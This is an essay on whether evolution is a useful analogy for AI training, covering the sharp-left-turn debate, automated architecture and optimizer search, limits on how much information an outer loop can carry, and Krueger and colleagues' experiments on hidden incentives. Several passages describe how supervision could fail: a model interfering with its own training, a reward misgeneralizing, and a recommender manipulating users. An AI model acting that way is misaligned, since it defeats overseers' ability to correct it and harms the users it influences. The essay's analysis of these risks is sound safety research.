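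In a footnote, Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. A search that acts only after a run of a million steps has a ratio of a million to one. In the translation experiment with population-based training, the outer loop could act every 2,000 steps, so the ratio was 2,000 to one. Both are far below a billion. Pope also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, and a later paper that got about the same performance with almost all of that inner computation removed. These examples support his view that AI training has no billionfold waste that a simple trick could eliminate. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because a robot can learn to chase dust without a billion updates.

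The condition about supervision bears more directly on alignment. Engineers, unlike evolution, can check a model as often as they like and change its training. Mowshowitz replies that supervision proves little unless it is effective. Fitness constantly constrains human culture, since cultures that produce few children tend to stay small, as celibate monastic movements did. Yet this constraint has not aligned culture with reproduction, and it has become less effective as cultural change has sped up relative to human lifetimes.

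Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here. A developer who checks a run once a week may still miss a misplaced reward, even though the run is not "without any supervision". Another commenter describes two ways supervision could fail. The model could learn so fast that corrections arrive too late, or it could interfere with its own training, for example by never trying the actions the training is meant to reinforce. An outer loop that receives only final scores would not detect either failure, so detecting them would depend on what people or other programs monitor during the run.

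### Whether evolution counts as evidence

Pope concludes that if evolution's mechanism is absent from AI development, forecasters should stop citing evolution at all. Mowshowitz finds this too strong. He argues that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would be more optimistic about AI, so the actual history must be some evidence.

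Pope answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let E be the fact that humans went through one:

$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid G)\,P(G) + P(E \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone gives G a 20% chance before considering human history, and thinks E was certain to happen if G is true. If E had a 10% chance without G, the probability of G rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%. But Pope thinks evolution's odd structure would have produced E with or without any general tendency. In that case E was certain either way, and the probability of G stays at 20%.

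Pope's reasoning is sound if he is right about the structure, but it does not extend to a search that shares evolution's structure. By his own account, that structure is enough to predict a mismatch, whether or not G is true. One of the lessons he does draw from evolution, all of which he regards as trivial, is that training a fresh copy of an architecture on different data will lead to different behaviour. That may well be trivial for ordinary training, but it is a practical warning for anyone who selects a reward function in one environment and uses it in another.

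### Byrnes and the genome as code

Two years earlier, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, had criticized the comparison on different grounds. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) split the analogy into three ingredients and argued that people will not use a process with all three to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can work out new subjects for itself as humans do.

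- *Outer and inner.* People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner algorithm, as evolution searched for the human brain.
- *Outer as lead designer.* The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and people look at the result without understanding how it works or even what kind of algorithm it is.
- *Inner as AGI.* The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself. A person can answer a hard question without waiting for evolution to produce a few more generations.

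Byrnes expects automated search to play some part in building AGI, because learning algorithms have settings that involve tradeoffs, and trying many values is often the best way to choose them. But a search over hyperparameters or architectures is "merely adjusting a handful of legible adjustable parameters" in an algorithm that people wrote. It lacks the second ingredient, because the engineers remain the lead designers and can still understand the design.

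He gives several reasons to expect this to continue. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. People had also invented every well-known learning algorithm. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a complicated mixture of learning methods, but people had written every part of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

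More generally, automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. That describes an image classifier, which runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. But one trial of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind the algorithm are fairly simple.

Byrnes prefers a different comparison, which he calls "genome = code":

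| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that people write for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained model behaves |

Evolution does not appear in the 2021 table because engineers have taken over its role. One reader objected that researchers had already evolved learning rules, and cited a 2021 search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning to predict future reward. Byrnes replied that the researchers had designed the search space to include that rule, and that the search supplied one short formula within a large body of human-written code. Part of his argument was that an outer loop that needs a full training run for each result gathers too little information to design an incomprehensible algorithm from nothing.

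This is a strong argument about who designs the learning algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about what the trained model will want. Choosing the dust reward over one for clean floors takes a single bit, and few people who read that reward in the code would guess that the robot will empty the flowerpots. Byrnes writes that he has no idea whether AGI would be easier to make safe if engineers designed it than if a search did, and he expects very difficult inner alignment problems either way.

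### Byrnes's later writing

Byrnes's view of automated search has hardly changed in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). He still compares the genome to code, and he agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AGI training for detailed lessons to be drawn from it. His table now includes evolution, which he matches with an outer-loop search that AI researchers may have run over "a handful of human-legible adjustable parameters".

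He is more worried than this might suggest, because he thinks a careful designer could also fail. To show this, he imagines that a demigod called Ev, rather than evolution, designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses their innate drives for sensible reasons. She tests groups of them in Africa, fixes some faults and adjusts some settings. Then she leaves until 2025.

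Ev finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, who take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed, and who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. New technology widened the gap between their conduct and her aim, as it did in the real history. Ev runs a small outer loop when she adjusts the settings, but the trouble comes instead from drives that looked right in testing and then went unsupervised for 100,000 years.

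*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) also concludes that the danger depends on the degree of supervision and not necessarily on cycles of generations. Byrnes agrees that supervision could make a large difference, and lists tools Ev lacked, such as reading a model's internals and monitoring it as it runs. But he doubts that people could keep up with a system that goes on discovering new ideas and options. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026) he still assumes that programmers will fill in the reward function themselves. His optimism about search, as opposed to AGI in general, depends on that assumption. If a search fills in the reward function, the setup is still readable code, but no person has thought through why that reward should lead to good behaviour.

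### Other candidates for the two levels

Some replies to Pope look for an evolution-like structure outside the search for training setups. One commenter points to in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a task from its input while its weights stay fixed. The commenter argues that intelligent thought is a far more efficient optimizer than gradient descent, so a model could start to accumulate knowledge much faster than training can correct it, even though nobody had designed an inner loop. The same commenter expects that evolution would have failed even if it had selected behaviour directly, without reward circuitry.

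Pope answers that by "inner optimizer" he means the brain's rule for updating itself, and that the commenter has confused this with the intelligence the rule builds. He also thought in 2023 that learning from a prompt and learning by gradient descent differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of about ten. On direct selection, he holds that evolution went wrong mainly because genes specify a tendency to learn, whereas a network's weights specify behaviour much more directly. The commenter is not persuaded, because if many rules fit the training data and most of them fail elsewhere, any selection process will probably pick a bad one unless something favours the good ones. This would be bad news for AI in general, but it would also mean that an outer loop adds little to the danger that training already poses.

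In 2025, a reader commenting on Pope's essay asked whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, comes close to meeting the three conditions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and on hard problems the model may reason at great length before it gets any reward. Another reader pointed out two differences from evolution. Training can use what the chain contains as well as the result, while evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values, because it isn't reset to random weights after each chain. The same reader expected developers to move towards reasoning that people can't read, which would weaken the first of these protections.

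Standard reinforcement learning also adjusts the probability of every step in the chain of thought, even if it scores only the final answer, so it acts on the reasoning more directly than natural selection acted on brains. In any case, the upper level here is ordinary training of weights. Long chains of thought might make a single training run more like evolution, but that isn't evidence about whether choosing the setup by search makes things worse.

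Another suggestion is that the whole AI industry acts as the outer loop. Many companies start training runs with losses that don't include human values. The approaches that do best on benchmarks attract money and imitators, and some companies may not test a model thoroughly until its run is over. Pope rejects comparing programmers to evolution, because programmers choose training methods for reasons quite unlike the causes that drive natural selection. He adds that no company is likely to suddenly gain 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its rivals. The commenter calls this a straw man, since a better algorithm could produce a jump in capabilities without that extra computing power.

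Pope's other answer is that nobody should want AI systems to be aligned with the industry's selection signals, such as benchmark scores and funding, so a mismatch might be welcome. This is true, but a model that doesn't care about benchmarks may not care about people either. The comparison with industry is also loose, because the companies' engineers understand much of what they copy and can reject an approach that scores well for bad reasons, while a search program that ranks setups by score alone can't.

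### Facts that would decide between the two cases

Much of the dispute comes down to facts about how developers build AI and how models respond to training:

1. *Do developers search over settings that shape goals?* Pope's claim that architectures are "values neutral" is a prediction that researchers can test, by changing one setting, retraining on the same data and comparing how the models behave. If he is right, most hyperparameter and architecture searches carry little of evolution's risk, and attention should go to searches over rewards and data.

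2. *How much of the design comes from search, and can engineers explain it?* Byrnes's argument would weaken if searches began to supply learning rules or reward functions that work for reasons nobody understands.

3. *Does the inner objective contain what the outer score measures?* Where it does, each run pushes the model towards the result that the search wants. Where it doesn't, Pope himself expects the two to separate in new conditions.

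4. *Do selected setups keep working on fresh models?* The relevant test trains a new model, preferably larger and on different data, and looks for behaviour that the search never scored.

5. *What can people notice and correct during a run?* The frequency of checks matters less than whether they would reveal a model that is learning the wrong thing while its score rises.

6. *Does the second level make misalignment worse?* Researchers could train one group of models directly on a criterion and another on a reward function that a search had selected for the same criterion, then move both to a changed environment. Pope's account predicts that the second group will go wrong more often if its reward leaves the criterion out. If both groups do equally badly, the fault lies in selecting for behaviour at all, as the commenter on in-context learning believes.

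## How much of an AI system's design automated search supplies

Byrnes expects people to remain the lead designers of AI, with search adjusting a few settings in algorithms they wrote. The computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks search could do most of the designing. In a 2019 paper, he contrasted two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers invent the parts one at a time, and someone eventually has to work out how to combine them. On the other route, people build an "AI-generating algorithm", an outer loop that learns to produce general AI much as evolution produced human intelligence. It would search over architectures and learning algorithms and generate the environments in which the AIs it produces learn.

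Clune argued mainly from the history of image recognition, where programs relied on features that engineers defined by hand until networks that learned their own features outperformed them. He expected learned architectures and learning rules to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) similarly starts from the observation that people still train networks with hand-designed optimizers, even though learned features have replaced hand-designed ones.

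The 2019 paper also discusses safety, and Clune returned to the subject in 2020 with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman. They asked whether people can control open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of stopping at a solution, without losing the creativity that makes it worth running. A search confined to designs that people already understand is easier to check but unlikely to find anything new. How urgent this problem is depends on how much outer loops have designed so far.

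### Architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small controller network to design image classifiers. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that the layer slides across an image. It had four options for each of these choices, and it also decided which earlier layers to connect to the new one. The system then trained the classifier and rewarded the controller according to the classifier's validation accuracy.

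Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, which took two weeks on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, according to White and colleagues. The best design it found had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. That was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of a similar kind, but the best hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison had an error rate of 3.46%.

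Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution instead of a controller. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, it drew 25 at random and copied the architecture of the most accurate one, usually changing one connection or operation. It then trained the new network and discarded the oldest. After 20,000 networks and about a week on 450 GPUs, the search produced AmoebaNet-A. An enlarged version set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark, and the researchers describe AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand designs.

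The search produced only two small modules. People chose the eight operations that a module could contain, how the modules stacked into a full network, and how many modules and filters to use.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much the search methods contributed by drawing architectures at random from the space that DARTS had searched. On CIFAR-10, random search that dropped poor candidates early reached an error rate of 2.85%, while the published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 2.89%. On a language benchmark, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. A hand-designed network beat both with 54.4.

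These gaps are too small to rank the methods, since a second run of the same random search with different random seeds scored 56.5. But they show that random search had looked worse than it was. On the language benchmark, the ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper with eight. Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping search tried more than 300, using about as much computing as DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent architecture-search papers from major conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

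If random draws from a set of options do nearly as well as the leading search methods, most of the quality must come from the options, which people chose. The search method still makes some difference. In the comparison by Real and colleagues, evolution beat a random search that trained every candidate in full.

### Starting from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, removed most of the human-designed parts. Their search built candidate programs from a set of 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, with no network layers, gradients or other machine-learning concepts. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The evolutionary search began with empty programs and changed their instructions at random.

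Good programs are rare in such a space. When the researchers generated random programs for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, only about one in 10 million was acceptable, even though they had restricted the space to make the task easier. For other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in a trillion.

Evolutionary search still found useful algorithms. In one experiment, researchers allowed only the operations that a two-layer neural network needs and scored programs on data produced by such a network. When programs were scored on a single task, the search produced one with that network's weights written into it. When they were scored on 100 tasks, each needing different weights, the search instead found backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. The variety of tasks therefore determined whether the search produced fixed knowledge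 or a way of learning.

A less restricted search used 10,000 parallel processes. Its best program classified pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The program also used a technique that nobody had asked for. After each prediction, it replaced its current weights with the sum of all its past weights, then restored the current weights at the start of each learning step. Validation has no learning steps, so the summed weights stayed in place and the search scored the program with different weights from those it used in training.

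The program's weight averaging was harmless, since engineers use a similar kind themselves. But the researchers had to tidy the code by hand and remove pieces one at a time to learn what each one did. Even a very small program can be hard to understand if a search produced it. However, the program was far from the leading models of its day, because the search space could not express some of the techniques they depended on.

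### Searching for optimizers

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar search to optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The searches started from AdamW, the usual hand-designed choice, because a trial of more than 2 million random programs had found nothing nearly as good. Each search repeatedly drew two programs and altered a copy of the better one, generating 200,000 to 300,000 programs in total. Together, the searches used about 3,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

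The search scored programs on models small enough to train in 20 minutes. In many runs, scores on these small tasks kept rising after results on larger tasks had begun to fall. So the researchers retested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline.

The search led to Lion, an optimizer a few lines long. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, combines it with the latest gradient, and uses the result only to decide whether each weight should go up or down. Every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a standard term that shrinks large weights. The researchers removed an unneeded arcsine and hyperbolic cosine from the program the search produced.

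Lion's gains were uneven. On one large image dataset, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computing. On the largest language dataset, with 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the usual optimizer, though they did slightly better on later tests. Google used Lion in systems such as its model for predicting clicks on search ads. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still treats it as an open question whether rules discovered on small tasks will carry over to full-scale language models.

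People can read the rule that defines Lion, but they usually can't read a learned optimizer that is a neural network. In *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) see "no formal difference" between choosing hyperparameters and training such a network, except that the network has many more numbers to set (197 in theirs).

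VeLO, from 2022, was a much larger attempt. Its outer loop used about 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate at ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained models faster than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, even after the researchers tuned Adam's learning rate for each task, and on about half of the tasks it was more than four times faster. It also developed its own schedule for changing the step size during a run, which engineers normally write by hand. VeLO needed no hyperparameter tuning, although *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users have to tell it in advance how many steps the run will take.

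VeLO worked less well outside the conditions of its own training. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters (weights) and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to stand still rather than walk. This need not be a limit of search in principle, since few of the tasks in VeLO's training involved models even 5% as large as those on which it began to fall behind.

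Later learned optimizers take far less compute to train. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained one called Celo in 24 GPU-hours, as described in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*. On 17 tasks it had not been trained on, Celo reached the final loss of a tuned Adam about 1.9 times faster. Its successor, Celo2, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters without becoming unstable.

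Much of this progress came from leaving less of the design to the search. Celo2 learns only the update rule, and people set the step size, because Celo had learned both and failed on large tasks. Celo2 also passes its output through a mathematical step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, and then rescales it by a fixed formula. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) first train a learned optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually switch to rewarding it for doing better. Their best version took less than 7 GPU-hours to train. It beat both hand-designed optimizers on models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion.

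So far, optimizers have not developed as Clune predicted. The attempt that relied most on search used the most compute, and the recent attempts that scale better rely more on human designs.

### What developers use in 2026

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still called hand-designed optimizers the dominant choice in practice. The leading companies publish little about how they choose their training setups, so they may run searches over data or rewards that outsiders don't know about. The best-documented search at a leading developer is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which mostly works on other parts of the system.

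AlphaEvolve improves computer code through a process resembling evolution. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool of programs. The user also provides a problem description and a first program to improve.

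*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses as scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits, and speeding up compiler output and matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI training. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025 and reported that one improvement made a matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If the faster code gives the same results as the old code, such changes do not directly affect what a model learns. A search for faster routines therefore carries little of evolution's risk, no matter how much of the code it writes.

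AlphaEvolve also relies on substantial human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Much of their design work had shifted from writing solutions to specifying how solutions would be tested.

### How much information selection can carry

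The record so far shows who designed what. Information theory can also put a limit on how much a search could have contributed. Suppose an outer loop trains N models and keeps the setup that scored best. If people or chance fixed the list of candidates beforehand, the results affect the outcome only through which candidate wins. There are N possible winners, so the results can convey at most

$$\log_2 N \ \text{bits}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R \log_2 N \ \text{bits over } R \text{ rounds}$$

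Picking the best of 1,000 runs supplies about 10 bits of information. A search with 50 rounds that picks the best of 20 runs in each can supply at most 50 × 4.32, or about 216 bits, which is enough for 27 characters of plain text.

The number of possible designs sets a second limit on how much information a search can supply. In the search that produced AmoebaNet-A, each cycle picked the best of 25 designs, which can convey 4.64 bits, so 20,000 cycles could convey about 93,000 bits. But about 98 bits are enough to specify any design this search could produce. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) introduced the search space, in which about 50 choices specify a design. Real and colleagues used a version with 40 choices, because they fixed how a module combines its intermediate results. Twenty of these choices select one of eight operations, at 3 bits each,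 and the other 20 select inputs, at about 1.9 bits each on average.

Some searches use the scores themselves and not just the ranking, so the log₂ N limit does not apply to them directly. Zoph and Le measured accuracy on 5,000 validation images, which allows 5,001 different scores, or at most 12.3 bits per run and about 157,000 bits over 12,800 runs. Most of this could not end up in the design. One of their 15-layer architectures took 195 bits to specify, with 90 bits for the filters (6 per layer) and 105 for yes-or-no choices about which layers to connect.

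Training a network with that architecture sets 4.2 million weights. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up 134 million bits, almost 700,000 times as much as the description of the architecture. A trained network doesn't use all of this capacity for what it has learned, but even 1% of it would be thousands of times larger than the description. Training sets so much more because gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every weight at every step, while the outer loop typically gets one score per run.

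The outer loop can supply much more information through a learned optimizer than by choosing an architecture from a fixed list of options. The 197 numbers in the small learned optimizer by Metz and colleagues take up about 6,300 bits, at 32 bits each. That is still tiny compared with the models the optimizer can train.

### What the limit leaves open

An outer loop that supplies 216 bits cannot specify a detailed set of values for a model, good or bad. If a model ends up with elaborate goals, the details must have come from its training data, its rewards or the parts of the setup that people designed. This supports Byrnes's argument about how little information an outer loop gathers. At 216 bits per search, matching the information capacity of the human genome would take about 28 million searches.

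But a few bits can have large consequences. A single bit gave the cleaning robot its dust reward. One bit can also determine whether a model learns by imitating people or by maximizing a reward, which could produce very different behaviour from the same architecture.

Lion, an optimizer found by a real search, is a milder example. Chen and colleagues trained the same image model with Lion and with AdamW. The Lion version made more errors on its training images but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new ones. Choosing between two known optimizers takes one bit, and here it affected how well the model generalized. This shows that a small choice in the setup can affect more than how quickly a model learns, though it doesn't show that an optimizer can change a model's values.

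A low limit on how much information a search can supply to a system's design doesn't show that the search is safe. Evolution relied on proxies partly because selection could convey so little information. A search that can supply only 10 bits can choose a reward that usually accompanies good results, but it can't specify every situation in which that reward would be misleading.

In population-based training (PBT), an outer loop repeatedly chooses which model in a population to copy. If it picks one of 20 models 200 times during a run, its choices convey at most 864 bits, but each copy also carries everything the chosen model has learned so far. If two models with identical settings have come to pursue different goals, and one goal happens to earn a higher score, PBT can spread that goal through the population. A search that keeps only the settings would train the next model from fresh weights,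 and that model might learn either goal.

Using language models to propose candidates weakens the limit further, because the count of selections doesn't include the models' knowledge. In AutoML-Zero, a task for which one random program in a trillion is good enough requires about 40 bits of selection. Suppose one in 100 proposals from a language model trained on the research literature is good enough. Selection then has to supply only about 7 bits, and the model's knowledge supplies the other 33. The same number of training runs can therefore produce a much more sophisticated design than it could with random changes.

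This also makes it harder to say who the lead designer is. Much of the model's knowledge comes from people's papers and code, but it can be combined without anyone choosing how or understanding the result. Clune's route to general AI becomes more plausible if the outer loop no longer has to discover every useful idea by trial and error.

The conflict between control and creativity that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described already affects such searches. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to look for new optimizers for language models. It notes that agents free to write any code often produce programs that don't run or are hard to audit, while agents limited to a narrow list of options produce only variants of known methods. As a compromise, its agents write in a small special-purpose language that can express many kinds of update rule but checks how the pieces fit together.

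## How an outer loop can reveal incentives that training hides

An outer loop can change what a model learns to do even when it supplies very little information. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained simple learners with and without an outer loop, using the same loss or reward. Some learners that behaved as intended under ordinary training stopped doing so once an outer loop selected among them.

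The experiments concern programs that can influence their own future data. Suppose a news site scores its recommendation program on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The program can raise its score by learning more about the readers, but the score also rises if readers with unusual tastes leave, or if everyone comes to like the same kind of article. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a program's input data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. Snow would also shift the data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the program didn't cause it.

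An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. On the news site, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden from a program trained on one click at a time, because the training doesn't connect today's recommendation with who visits next week. A program might not pursue the incentive even if it is revealed, for instance if the program can't work out which articles make people leave.

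Hiding an incentive is attractive because nobody can write a reward that penalizes every way of manipulating readers, but a learning rule that can't pick up the incentive blocks all of them. Such a rule also avoids a side effect of penalties. A program penalized whenever readers' tastes change has an incentive to keep them from being persuaded by good arguments. But this protection comes from the learning rule rather than the loss, so a change to the training setup can accidentally remove it.

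### A worse prediction that pays off later

In the simpler of two tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is always zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and is exactly zero in the other. The learner never observes the state but can influence it. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

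A prediction just above 0.5 increases the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and reduces it by σ² in the next. If σ² is 1, each such prediction lowers the total expected error. Gradient descent never leads to these predictions, because each step uses only the current round's error, which pulls the prediction back towards zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which periodically copies the weights and settings of the best learners over those of the worst. PBT tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its loss in the last round before copying. With a large population, learners often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, which they almost never did under gradient descent alone.

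### A prisoner's dilemma across time

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here, the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

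In either row, defecting now earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But cooperating now moves the learner to the lower row next round, where either action earns 1 more. Suppose two learners both cooperated last round. One then defects every round, earning 0.5 in the first round and −0.5 in each later one. The other keeps cooperating and earns 0 every round. The defector is ahead after one round, level after two, and falls another 0.5 behind in every round after that.

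Each learner has a single weight, which sets its probability of cooperating, and it can't observe its last move. If that probability is p, its average reward in the long run is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)$$

The first p is the reward gained from having cooperated last round, and the ½p is the reward lost by cooperating now. Always cooperating therefore earns an average reward of 0, and always defecting earns −0.5. The inner loop used REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when reward follows it, and counted only the reward from the same round. That reward includes the loss from cooperating but not the later gain, so training drives p towards zero. This is the intended result, and a learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

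The learners passed without an outer loop but often failed with PBT, by cooperating. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and there were few enough training steps between rounds of copying. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to act before training has turned all the learners into defectors.

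Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. Given the distribution of the learners' random starting weights, the most cooperative of 10 should typically begin with p at about 0.82, and the most cooperative of 1,000 with p at about 0.96. REINFORCE also changes the weight of a learner at 0.96 about seven times more slowly than that of one at 0.5, because the curve that turns the weight into a probability is flatter near 1. This gives PBT time to copy an extreme cooperator before it changes much.

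In both tests, the outer loop used the same loss or reward that trained the learners. Matching the inner and outer objectives is therefore not enough to make the two loops push the same way, because they can still differ in how they weigh a present choice against its later results. The outer loop didn't add the incentive, since the game rewarded cooperation all along. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, described meta-learning as able to "create a hidden incentive", so the later wording is more exact.

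### Why one round is enough

PBT produced cooperation even when it copied after every round and scored only that round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon is not needed to explain the result. In any single round, a defector always scores higher than a cooperator with the same history.

This happens because learners with different habits usually have different histories. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is probably in the better row of the table. Its score in a single round is therefore evidence of its habit. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and one learner, A, that switches to defecting. There is no inner training, and PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after each round.

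| Round | A | B | Other three | PBT then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | A over B |
| 2 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | B over A |
| 3 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator over A |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator over A |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator over B |

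The paper covers the first two rounds and expects the cycle to repeat. Applying its rules to later rounds gives a stronger result, because the copying removes both defectors by the end of round 5. Defection helps a learner for one round, while it still benefits from an earlier act of cooperation, but after that it leads to the learner being replaced.

To separate this effect from that of a longer time horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the whole interval. These learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round. So a longer time horizon is enough to reveal the incentive, even without PBT.

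They also removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The estimates were simple averages of same-round rewards, and the learner picked at random 10% of the time. In three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, the learner cooperated in about 80% to 90% of rounds. Ten of 30 runs failed in this way, and failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

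The averages mislead the learner because they mix rewards from different periods. When the learner has been cooperating and tries defecting, it earns 0.5, so defection starts to look better and it switches. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 a round, which lowers the average for defection until the learner returns to cooperating. In the failed runs, the estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. In the runs that passed, the learner settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

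Krueger and colleagues produced this failure by starting each learner in the cooperative state and giving it an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without a start of this kind, every learner defected. But *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found something similar in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two Q-learners that had no memory of past play. Over 100 simulations at each of several reward levels, the pair cycled in and out of cooperation when the gains from cooperating were large, although defection was always the better move in a single round. A poor choice of learning rule, like an outer loop, can therefore reveal a hidden incentive.

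### Which outer loops the tests cover

PBT and the REINFORCE outer loop both act directly on the learners' weights many times per run. A search that keeps only the best settings discards those weights, along with any cooperative behavior the learners acquired.

An outer loop could still favour settings that lead to such habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, an untrained learner with p at 0.5 averages −0.25, while a fully trained defector averages −0.5. A search that ranked learning rates by final reward would therefore select the lowest available, since slow learners would be less far along in learning to defect. This is an inference from the rewards, not a result from the paper's experiments, and the effect is weaker than the one PBT produced.

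### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next built a simulation closer to the news example, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. In each step, one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and chooses the top article. Users become more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them, and more loyal types visit more often. Seeing an article also makes that type of user more interested in its topic, an assumption based on evidence that repeated exposure to fake news makes people more inclined to believe it.

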